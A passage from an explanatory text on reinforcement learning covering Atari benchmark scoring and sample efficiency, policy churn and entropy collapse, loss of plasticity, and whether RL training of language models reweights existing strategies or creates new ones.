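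Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the human reference gets 1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual reference scores. On this scale, the new method in *NASDAQ* scores 6.2 on Boxing, 0.53 on Breakout and 0.14 on Alien. The mean is 2.3, more than twice the human level, although the agent is below that level on two of the three games. The median is 0.53, and it would be the same if the agent had learned nothing on Alien.

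Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) as a compromise between the mean and the median. It pools the runs from all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 26 games and five runs of each, it averages the middle 65 of 130 scores. A very high score on one game cannot dominate the result, and failure on nearly half the games lowers it sharply. But an agent can fail completely on six of the 26 games without those failures being included in the average, so Agarwal and colleagues also report how far runs fall short of the human level on average.

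They also recommend plotting a performance profile, which shows, for each score, the share of runs that exceed it. If one agent's profile is higher everywhere, that agent is better at every target score. Profiles often cross, and then which agent is better depends on the target, as it did for A and B.

Each of these summaries needs a confidence interval, which Agarwal and colleagues compute by bootstrapping. For each game, they randomly draw as many runs as they originally had, with replacement, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. They then recalculate the summary, repeat this thousands of times, and take the range containing the middle 95% of the results. This works reasonably well with ten runs per game, but with three the intervals are too narrow.

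Agarwal and colleagues ran each of five published algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the results. The published figures put the algorithm DER behind OTR, but the medians varied so much that DER may well be better. With medians, researchers needed about 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement reliably and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement. They needed fewer with the interquartile mean (IQM). Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs.

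The scoring procedure could matter as much as chance variation between runs. The published results for the algorithm CURL used maximum scores from during training instead of final scores. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL.

### Atari from 38 days of play to two hours

The games come from the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind published Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play dozens of these games from the screen image by combining the value rule with a neural network. It trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of continuous play.

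Over the next few years, record scores rose partly because researchers used more data. According to Dorner, the most ambitious projects had reached 90 billion frames per game, 450 times as many as DQN. Efficiency also improved. The number of frames needed to match DQN's median score halved about every 11 months, and the number needed to match stronger reference agents halved every 10 to 18 months. Dorner compared the records with the best results at 200 million frames and attributed roughly half of the progress to the additional data. These trends are uncertain because they rest on few data points from published training curves.

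In 2020 Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced Atari 100k, a benchmark that limits an agent to 100,000 steps on each of 26 games. An agent usually acts once every four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play, per game. The human reference is a professional games tester who had about two hours of practice.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat that reference on both the mean and the median within the limit. The agent learns a model of the game and uses it to look ahead before each move. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the agent to tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints.

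Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, reached the human level without using a model to look ahead. Their agent, BBF, stores its experience and trains on it repeatedly, making eight updates for every step in the game, whereas DQN made one for every four steps. This much repetition makes a network overfit its early experience, so BBF partly resets its weights at regular intervals and relearns from the stored data.

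BBF also changes its learning target during training. The target is the sum of the actual rewards over the next n steps plus the agent's own estimate of the value after that. A larger n speeds up learning but worsens the asymptote, a trade-off much like the one between A and B. BBF starts with n = 10 after each reset and reduces it to 3, which performed better than fixing n at either value.

| Agent | Year | Mean | Median | IQM |
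|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, with 500 times the data | 2015 | 2.20 | 0.959 | – |
| SimPLe | 2020 | 0.33 | – | – |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.904 | 1.160 | at least 1.0 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.428 | 1.286 | – |
| Stabilised deep Q-learning | 2026 | 1.799 | 1.045 | 1.070 |

The last row comes from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), whose agent has the highest IQM in its comparison. The agent leads BBF by only 0.025, the aggregate table gives no intervals, and the comparison omits EfficientZero V2, which has a higher mean and median. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still called EfficientZero V2 the state of the art, and its own agent had a mean of 1.34. Gains on this benchmark were large between 2020 and 2023 and have been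 modest since.

An agent with an aggregate score above 1 can also be below the human level on many games. The 2026 agent beats the human reference on 14 of the 26 games, and BBF does so on 12. The reference is not an especially high standard. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), no agent has averaged 80% of human world-record scores, although many trained on far more than two hours of play.

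An agent could also score well by memorising moves, because the original games contain no randomness and the same sequence of moves always has the same result. Machado and colleagues wrote a program, the Brute, that searches for a good sequence and replays it. On Asterix, it scored 6,909 points to DQN's 3,501. When they made the game repeat the player's previous action 25% of the time, the Brute's score fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. Schwarzer and colleagues found that the same change did little harm to BBF, so its efficiency does not depend on replaying fixed sequences.

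### What the count of steps leaves out

Atari 100k counts only steps in the game. BBF uses 500 times less data than DQN but makes only about 16 times fewer updates (800,000 compared with about 12.5 million), and each update trains a much larger network. Some of the gain in sample efficiency therefore comes from using more computation per game step.

Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, measured this trade-off. They ran BBF with two updates per step to save computation, and it reached an IQM of 0.84. Five BBF-sized networks that averaged their value estimates reached 0.96 on the same amount of play, but needed about eight times the GPU-hours. A single network about the same size as the five combined reached 0.72 and needed 14 times the GPU-hours, so additional parameters help only if the algorithm can train them without overfitting.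 With five seeds per game, the exact margins are uncertain.

Agents with a world model can practise without using up their budget of real steps. They train a network to predict the next state and reward from the current state and an action, then try out actions inside its predictions. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes this as moving trial and error from the real world into the learned model. The agent may take many more simulated steps than real ones, and the benchmark counts only the real ones. EfficientZero V2 instead uses its model to search through possible sequences of actions. It trains its policy to imitate the actions selected by the search, and uses new searches to update the values it gives to old experience. The model's predictions contain errors, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these accumulate over DreamerV3's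 simulated sequences of 15 steps.

Ignoring computation when comparing learners makes sense if real steps are the scarce resource. A physical robot arm wears out and can move only so fast, while a simulated one needs only processor time. In a video game that runs thousands of times faster than real play, the agent that learns from the fewest frames may need the most computation to train.

Leaving tuning runs out of the count is harder to justify, because they use real steps. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) retuned Rainbow, an improved version of DQN from 2017, for training on little data. Its median score rose to 20% of the human level at 100,000 steps, compared with 10% for SimPLe, a world-model agent designed for this setting. Dorner concludes that some of the apparent progress in 2019 came more from new attention to small budgets than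 from new ideas about learning.

An agent's learning curve doesn't show the experience used to tune its training method, and automated tuning can use a lot of it. *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) searched for an additional training objective that would help agents learn control tasks quickly. Each round of the search trained 100 candidates and scored them by the approximate area under their learning curves over 500,000 steps. One round could therefore use 50 million steps, 500 times as many as a 100,000-step test allows, and the whole search took 16,000 GPU-hours for each of three tasks. The objective it found also worked on other tasks, so one search can serve several, but the final agent's efficiency still depends on the experience used in the search.

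A partial remedy is to tune on one set of games and test on another, as Machado and colleagues recommend. Schwarzer and colleagues checked their design choices on 29 games outside the benchmark, and the choices generally helped even more there than on the benchmark games.

Pretraining also leaves some of the agent's experience out of the sample count, though openly. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) limits an agent's interactions with the task but lets it learn beforehand from existing data of any quality. This is a reasonable test for a company that already has recordings of a task, but it doesn't measure how efficiently the agent would learn without them.

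### Language models and people

Pretrained language models are the extreme case of prior knowledge reducing the number of samples a learner needs. A model might become much better at mathematics after 1,000 graded answers, while an agent needs 100,000 steps to learn Pong. A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information, so 1,000 grades carry at most 125 bytes, about as much as one sentence of plain text. That is too little to teach a model algebra, so the grades could only steer a model that already had most of the ability it needed, or could work out the rest from the questions.

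The same training would fail on a network with random weights, because such a network would almost never write a correct answer for GRPO to reinforce. Consistent with this, Shen and colleagues found that models with more pretraining learn faster from reinforcement. A pretrained model can be sample-efficient at adapting to a new task, but that efficiency comes from pretraining and reinforcement learning together, and pretraining may have used hundreds of billions of tokens. Reinforcement learning can also use many rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, trained on millions of graded answers.

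People are often the standard for sample efficiency, and in some games they need far less practice than artificial agents. Schwarzer and colleagues note that a person would need tens of thousands of years to play as much as AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, or OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. On Atari games, however, the best agents match a human tester's typical performance after about the same amount of play.

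An adult who sits down to a new game, however, can already see objects, expects a ball to bounce, and has probably learned other games, so the tester's curve begins with an advantage like that of the pretrained version of A. BBF starts with random weights and has to learn even to pick out the ball. On the games where BBF matches the tester, it may have gained more during those two hours than the tester did, although it went over its experience many times to do so.

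With everything they have already learned, people clearly pick up many tasks from little experience, but it remains open how much of that comes from a better way of learning and how much from a better starting point. The Atari human reference score cannot settle this because it is a single score taken after practice, with no record of how the tester improved. A better comparison would plot learning curves for people and agents on a game whose images, controls and rules resembled nothing the people knew.

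## How feedback keeps changing a policy after the score levels off

A flat learning curve can mean that the policy has stopped changing, that it is shifting only between behaviours that earn the same reward, or that it is improving on some problems and getting worse on others at the same rate. Suppose a program can leave a maze by going up and then left, or left and then up, in the same number of steps. If it switches from taking one route 90% of the time to 10% of the time, its return doesn't change. Similarly, if a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, then learns five more and forgets five others, its score stays at 70. A policy can also change in ways the score doesn't measure. During one stretch of training OpenAI's o3, the model's reasoning changed while its rate of misaligned actions did not.

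To tell these cases apart, we have to compare the policies themselves, or at least their scores question by question. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measures policy change as the amount of probability that has moved, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. By this measure, the maze program's policy has changed by 0.8 at the junction, out of a maximum of 1, although its learning curve is flat.

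### When the updates stop

Updates under the value rule fade out gradually, but GRPO's can stop abruptly, because a group with identical rewards contributes nothing. The better the model gets at a question, the more often this happens:

| Accuracy on the question | Groups of 16 with identical rewards | Average number of answers needed to get both a right and a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | 3 |
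| 90% | 19% | 10 |
| 99% | 85% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 1,000 |

The last column uses a formula from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the accuracy. It gives the same numbers for accuracies of 10%, 1% and 0.1% as for 90%, 99% and 99.9%, so very hard questions need as many samples as very easy ones.

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of questions for which every sampled answer was correct kept rising during training. This left fewer useful questions in each batch and made the updates noisier. To address this, the recipe uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups of answers with identical rewards and keeps generating answers until the batch is full. Adding it after the recipe's other techniques raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%.

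Sampling the extra answers can take a lot of compute. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, 15.75% of 20,832 groups provided no training signal. Replacing them took 1.87 times as many sampled answers and about 40% more training time, so the final version went back to GRPO. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to avoid the extra sampling by predicting a question's difficulty before the model answers it.

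*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that dynamic sampling also has a side effect on hard questions. The discarded groups contain only wrong answers, all with an advantage of zero, so removing them strengthens the average push against a wrong answer but hardly changes the average push towards a correct one. At 1% accuracy and 16 answers per group, the push against a wrong answer becomes about seven times as strong. But the advantages in each remaining group still sum to zero, so the imbalance is only in the average per answer.

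A model's answers to a question can change even when that question provides no reward signal, because updates from other questions alter the same weights. GRPO's penalty for drift from the reference model, usually the base model, can also change those answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined 190 mathematics problems on which a model's 512 sampled answers had been either all right or all wrong. On these problems the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the update. The penalty can therefore pull the model's answers to a mastered question back towards the base model's until errors reappear and restore the reward signal.

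### Where a penalty makes the policy settle

With a penalty, training maximises the expected reward minus b times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. This divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the base probability. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective, so reward − b × log(new probability / base probability) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging this condition, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does in a short proof, gives

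optimal probability ∝ base probability × e^(reward/b)

Suppose the base model is correct 20% of the time, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The odds of a correct answer start at 0.25, and the optimum multiplies them by e^(1/b). Accuracy at the optimum is 40% for b = 1, 65% for b = 0.5 and 99.98% for b = 0.1. A curve that levels off at 65% may therefore reflect the choice of b rather than the limit of what the model could learn. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that maximising this objective is the same as minimising the policy's divergence from the optimal distribution. The formula assumes raw rewards, and GRPO's rescaling moves the point of balance.

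The penalty also determines the mixture of correct answers. Suppose the 20% consists of two correct methods, A at 15% and B at 5%. The optimum multiplies both by the same factor, so A remains three times as common as B. With b = 0.5, they rise to 49% and 16%.

Without a penalty, every mixture of A and B is equally good once wrong answers have disappeared. The policy-gradient rule still favours A, because the agent samples it more often and therefore reinforces it more often. If a simple softmax policy follows the average update exactly, with all wrong answers treated as one action, the probabilities change like this:

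| Accuracy | Method A | Method B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 3 |
| 90% | 83% | 6.7% | 12 |
| 99% | 96.5% | 2.5% | 39 |
| 99.9% | 99.1% | 0.8% | 120 |

Method B is always correct, yet it loses two-thirds of its remaining probability as accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%, a rise that would be hard to see on a learning curve.

Cheng and colleagues prove a similar result for their simplified policy, which without a penalty collapses to the valid strategies that were most probable at the start. In a real model trained on mathematics, they found the average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such collapse to the objective of maximising expected reward, which the penalty opposes but does not remove. A very weak penalty may not preserve variety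 either. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network that cannot represent the exact optimum may come closest to it by concentrating on a few correct answers. Many recent recipes have no penalty. *DAPO* drops it because a model learning to write long reasoning has to move far from its starting point.

### What keeps a policy moving

Even a very simple policy keeps changing if the step size is constant and rewards are noisy. For example, if two levers each give a reward of 1 on 70% of pulls, the agent's estimates of their values never settle, so the lever with the higher estimate keeps changing. An agent that favours the lever with the higher estimate switches between the two indefinitely, while its average reward stays at 0.7.

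Language models can drift even when the rewards contain no information. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on random rewards, and the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability, still changed. The algorithm limits how far a token's probability may move. The limit on decreases raised the entropy, and the limit on increases lowered it.

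Schaul and colleagues measured how quickly policies change in an older generation of value-based agents. They compared copies of an agent's network that were one update apart on 15 Atari games, and counted how often the action with the highest estimated value had changed. A single update changed it in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, a descendant of DQN, and in about 6% for R2D2, which has a quite different design. The researchers call this rapid change policy churn. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000.

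On Pong, each update late in training still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states, even though the score had levelled off and play was arguably optimal. This churn does little harm in states where the choice hardly matters, such as when the ball is moving away from the paddle. Counting changed actions can also exaggerate how much the network has changed. If one action's estimate rises from 0.699 to 0.701 and another's stays at 0.700, the preferred action flips, but a softmax policy would barely change.

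Schaul and colleagues found that churn stayed high when they trained on data from a fixed policy, but dropped sharply when only a linear part of the network could learn. They attribute churn mainly to noisy updates in a deep network, where a change based on a few dozen moves can alter the network's output in every state. Some churn is useful because it makes the agent try different actions. DoubleDQN still learned many games well without deliberate random actions. When it also had to act using a copy of the network updated only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games.

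Further training can improve a language model's performance on other problems after its training score has levelled off. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trained a model on a single mathematics question. Training accuracy levelled off before step 100, but scores on other problems kept improving. Much later, the model's answers to the training question turned into long, unintelligible text in several languages with the correct calculation mixed in, while its answers to test questions remained normal. The model generated 1,024 answers per step, so even at 99.9% accuracy about one answer per step would be wrong, which could have left some reward signal.

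A plateau may also be a period of slow improvement. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) restarted a run from an apparent plateau and continued it for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the scoring ignored whether the answer had the required format.

### Falling entropy and lost alternatives

A policy can also become less able to change. Entropy is the average of −log(probability) over the policy's choices, so it is 0.69 for two equally likely actions, 0.06 for a 99–1 split and 0 for certainty. When entropy is very low, the model writes nearly identical answers to the same question, and GRPO has little to compare. *DAPO* observed this collapse early in its runs and traced part of it to the usual 20% limit on probability increases. A token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the limit applies, while a token at 90% can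 rise to 100%. Raising the upper limit to 28% kept entropy higher and raised the AIME score by two points.

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites an earlier finding that performance R and entropy H follow R = −a·e^H + b, where a and b are fitted constants. Under this formula, performance cannot exceed b − a, which it reaches at zero entropy, so a plateau would mean that the model had no entropy left.

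Later comparisons do not support such a general rule. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the correlation between entropy and performance depends heavily on the task. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained models of two sizes with six algorithms and found that the order of the runs by entropy did not match their order by accuracy. One algorithm drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its models scored 61% and 71% on a set of mathematics problems.

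Entropy is ambiguous because it combines variety among correct answers with variety among wrong ones. A model that is always correct and uses two methods equally often has an entropy of about 0.7. So does a model that uses a single correct method 86% of the time and spreads the remaining 14% evenly over eight wrong answers, but only the first has kept an alternative correct method. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring variety separately for correct and incorrect answers. They found that entropy per token was generally higher in failed answers, so a fall in total entropy can partly reflect the removal of errors. But the variety of correct methods also shrank to some extent in every trained model for which they could report it.

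One of Yu and colleagues' runs failed in a way that combined low variety with the vanishing group signal. Accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. The model's answers had begun to reach the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. With nearly every answer wrong, most updates carried no reward signal that could have reversed the failure. Yu and colleagues ran each algorithm only once per model size, so their results don't show how often runs get stuck this way.

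Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, examined which alternatives training removes. They found that GRPO suppressed words such as "wait" and "however" in places where they had a low probability but could start a new line of reasoning. This is compatible with the rise of "wait" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because a word can become more frequent overall if the model is nearly certain to use it in some places, even while the word disappears as an occasional alternative in others.

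Rewarding entropy directly made training collapse even sooner, because it also raised the probability of irrelevant words such as "cost". Huang and colleagues instead use the model's own probabilities to separate useful alternatives from noise. At each position, they discard tokens less than 2% as likely as the most likely token. If a rare token survives this filter but appears in an answer with negative advantage, a penalty keeps its probability from falling towards zero.

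With this method, a 32-billion-parameter model trained stably for 3,000 steps, and a 14-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier method by an average of 2.66 points across five mathematics benchmarks. Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL run kept improving for 7,400 steps, about 3.5 times as long as ProRL, an earlier prolonged run. Their recipe also leaves out groups without a signal.

Questions that a model already answers correctly can still be useful if training makes its answers more varied. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) forced broader exploration on largely mastered problems and reported a gain of 15.1% over GRPO on the 2025 AIME for a 4-billion-parameter model.

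### Networks that stop learning

In other cases, the rewards remain informative but the network has lost the ability to learn from them. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a simple linear network, or worse, although the tasks had not become harder. The networks had become bad at learning new tasks, which is different from forgetting old ones.

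The same happened in reinforcement learning, even on a task that never changed. A simulated ant-like robot trained with PPO improved for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. The data it learned from changed as its own behaviour changed. Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they hardly ever produced an output, and the weights had grown steadily.

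Dohare and colleagues prevented most of the damage with a penalty on large weights. They did better by also resetting a tiny share of the least-used units at each step, a method they call continual backpropagation. BBF's periodic resets serve a similar purpose. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) suggests that loss of plasticity may also explain primacy bias, in which an agent's early learning harms its later learning.

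A network that has lost plasticity can have the same flat curve as one with nothing left to learn. Training a fresh network on the same task can distinguish the two. Dohare and colleagues made this comparison on an image task that grew from 5 to 100 classes. The continuously trained network was ahead at first, but ended 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 classes. They could not run such tests on large language models because of the cost, so it remains unclear how much plasticity these models lose during a typical reinforcement-learning run.

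### When no final policy is expected

In some environments, settling permanently on one policy would be a mistake. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a problem as continual if none of the best agents ever stops learning. It describes an agent as switching among a fixed set of basic policies, such as all those that one network can represent with different weights. The agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it behaves like a single member of that set.

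Whether an agent counts as learning depends on the set of policies it is compared with. A language model with frozen weights has stopped learning if the set includes a policy for every possible setting of its weights. But if every policy in the set ignores earlier messages, the same model may never settle on one, because it keeps adapting in context.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with a grid world that switches among ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. The chance of a switch is 0.1% per step, so one happens about every 1,000 steps, and the agent gets no direct sign of it. An agent with a constant step size of 0.1 received more reward on average than one that reduced its step size to zero, because a constant step size lets the agent keep adapting after each switch. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 0 for 1,000 pulls and then 1 on every pull. After the change,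 an estimate with a step size of 0.1 passes 0.5 in seven pulls, while a plain average of all rewards takes 1,000 pulls to reach 0.5.

The learning curve of a good continual learner often looks like a sawtooth. When Dohare and colleagues changed the friction under the robot's feet every 2 million steps, the scores of the agents that kept their plasticity dropped at each change and then recovered. Such curves have no single asymptote, so the useful measures are the average reward over many changes, the depth of each drop and the speed of recovery. If recoveries on tasks of similar difficulty become slower or stop at lower scores, that is a sign of lost plasticity. An averaged curve shows these features only if the changes happen at the same time in every run. If they come at random times, averaging over many runs can flatten the sawtooth, even though every agent is still learning.

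## Policy refinement: reweighting old strategies or finding new ones

When training raises a model's score, the model may be choosing a good strategy more often, making fewer mistakes with its usual strategy, or using a strategy it practically never used before. The first two are forms of policy refinement. The third goes beyond refinement, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning produces it in language models.

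All three changes can produce the same learning curve. Suppose a model solves quadratic equations by trial and error in 90% of its answers, with a 20% success rate, and by factoring in the other 10%, with a 70% success rate. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 70% = 25%. If it instead uses factoring in 90% of its answers and trial and error in 10%, accuracy rises to 65%. If the original proportions stay the same but trial and error starts to succeed 64% of the time, accuracy also rises to about 65%. Accuracy reaches 65% as well if the quadratic formula, which the model used in one answer in a million, now appears in 80% of its answers and works 75% of the time, while the other 20% keep the original mixture of methods.

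### Separating choice from execution

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, separated choosing a strategy from executing it by controlling which strategies a small language model knew before reinforcement learning began. Some problems gave a starting number and a series of operations, and asked for the result. Others gave the operations and the result, and asked for the starting number. The model could work forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Both strategies can solve both types, but each is much easier to use on one of them. The arithmetic used only 11 numbers, with scrambled names, so that the model could not rely on sums it had seen in pretraining.

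They taught one copy of the model backward reasoning only, another forward reasoning only, and a third both, using problems with two to five operations. They then trained each copy with GRPO, either on problems of the same length or on problems with six to nine operations. These are some of the accuracies on the longer problems:

| Strategies taught | Problem asks for | Before RL | After RL on short problems | After RL on long problems |
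|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | starting number | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Backward only | result | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Both | starting number | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |
| Both | result | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |

The copy taught only backward reasoning became almost perfect on the problems that suited that strategy and made no progress on the others. The copy taught both strategies learned to match the strategy to the problem within about 40 updates, and its execution kept improving long after that. Execution improved only when the training problems were longer than those used to teach the strategies.

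When a model gets better at choosing among its existing strategies, its general style can seem to have changed. When 90% of the training problems asked for the result, about 90% of the model's answers came to use forward reasoning, because it suited those problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that self-correction may have become more common in DeepSeek-R1 for the same reason. They saw no new strategy appear in any run, but they tested only one model with 1.5 billion parameters, on one artificial task, in runs of at most 1,000 updates.

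### How rare is "never"?

In that experiment, the researchers knew which strategies they had taught. With an ordinary language model, they have to sample answers and look. The softmax rule gives every token a probability above zero, so a base model gives some probability to every possible answer, including every correct proof. A sample can therefore show only that a strategy is rare, and how rare depends on the size of the sample. This table gives the chance that a strategy does not appear at all:

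| True frequency | Missed by 16 answers | Missed by 256 | Missed by 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 0.0002% | practically never |
| 1% | 85% | 7.6% | 0.003% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 77% | 36% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 97% | 90% |

Training draws far more samples than most tests do, so it can find strategies that look absent from the base model in a test. In the run that Cheng and colleagues used to study reasoning strategies, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 questions at every one of 200 updates. That makes about 1.6 million answers in total, or about 34 per distinct question. A strategy that appears once in 10,000 answers would be missing from the samples for nearly every question, but would appear about 160 times over the run. GRPO would reinforce it strongly each time it produced the only correct answer in its group.

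### Pass@N

Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct. If a single answer to a problem is correct with probability p, at least one of N is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, and Pass@N is the average of this probability over all problems.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one 60% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After training, the model solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second.

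| N | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 53% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who reads a single answer, but if they can generate 256 answers and check them with a program, the base model is better.

The fall in Pass@256 could mean that the trained model has lost the ability to solve the second problem, or only that it solves it less often. If it still solved that problem 0.1% of the time, the model's Pass@256 would be 61% and its Pass@4,096 would be 99%. A rise in probability can just as easily be mistaken for a new ability. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 1%, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts goes from 10% to almost 100%. Pass@1 for that problem has risen by only about one percentage point, and the model may just be using an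 old strategy more often.

### The case that training only sharpens the base model

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Pass@N to argue that current training with verifiable rewards makes a model more efficient without giving it new reasoning abilities. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with trained versions, mostly released by other groups, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better at N = 1, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as N rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at N = 128. In the researchers' own training run, Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while Pass@256 fell.

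Lucky guesses could explain some of this effect but are unlikely to explain all of it. A mathematics grader usually checks only the final answer, and answers to AIME questions are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of answering a given question correctly at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The curves also crossed in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

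They also tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's answers. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the answers the base model was most likely to write.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the test covered two AIME problems, with 16 answers each from the base and trained models, and because an average over tokens can easily hide one decisive choice. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, all routine except one that starts an unusual approach and has a probability of 0.1% under the base model. That token raises the answer's perplexity by only about 0.7%, although the base model would take this approach only once in 1,000 attempts.

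By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, raised the whole Pass@N curve. This makes sense because distillation can supply answers that the model would hardly ever have sampled, whereas GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model has sampled itself.

Falling entropy explains part of the loss in coverage, the share of problems solved at large N. When the researchers made the trained model's sampling more random to match the base model's entropy, its Pass@N improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

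These results are good evidence that the recipes of 2025 often narrowed coverage. They do not establish the stronger claim that the base model sets a limit on what training can achieve. The comparisons stop at about 1,000 samples, and the researchers leave open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model.

### The case that training expands what a model can do

ProRL, a prolonged training run from 2025, is the usual counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning only reweights old strategies. According to Cheng and colleagues, it broadened coverage, with substantial gains mostly on tasks where the base model had solved few problems. On those tasks, a test is most likely to miss a strategy that the base model already has but rarely uses, so broader coverage alone does not show that ProRL created new strategies.

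Other evidence comes from combining skills. A model may be able to do two operations separately but fail to apply one to the result of the other. In 2025 Lifan Yuan and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine its existing skills in this way. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of ordinary mathematics problems so that the second needs the answer to the first, then tests models on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4% on these chains after training on pairs, compared with 40.3% after ordinary training. The model had never trained on a chain of three, so it had learned something about linking problems that went beyond the pairs.

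In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) looked more directly at the structure of solutions, which a Pass@N score alone would not reveal. They used Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target, and drew each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. Trained models succeeded with more numbers than they had trained on and with unseen tree shapes. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on right-heavy trees.

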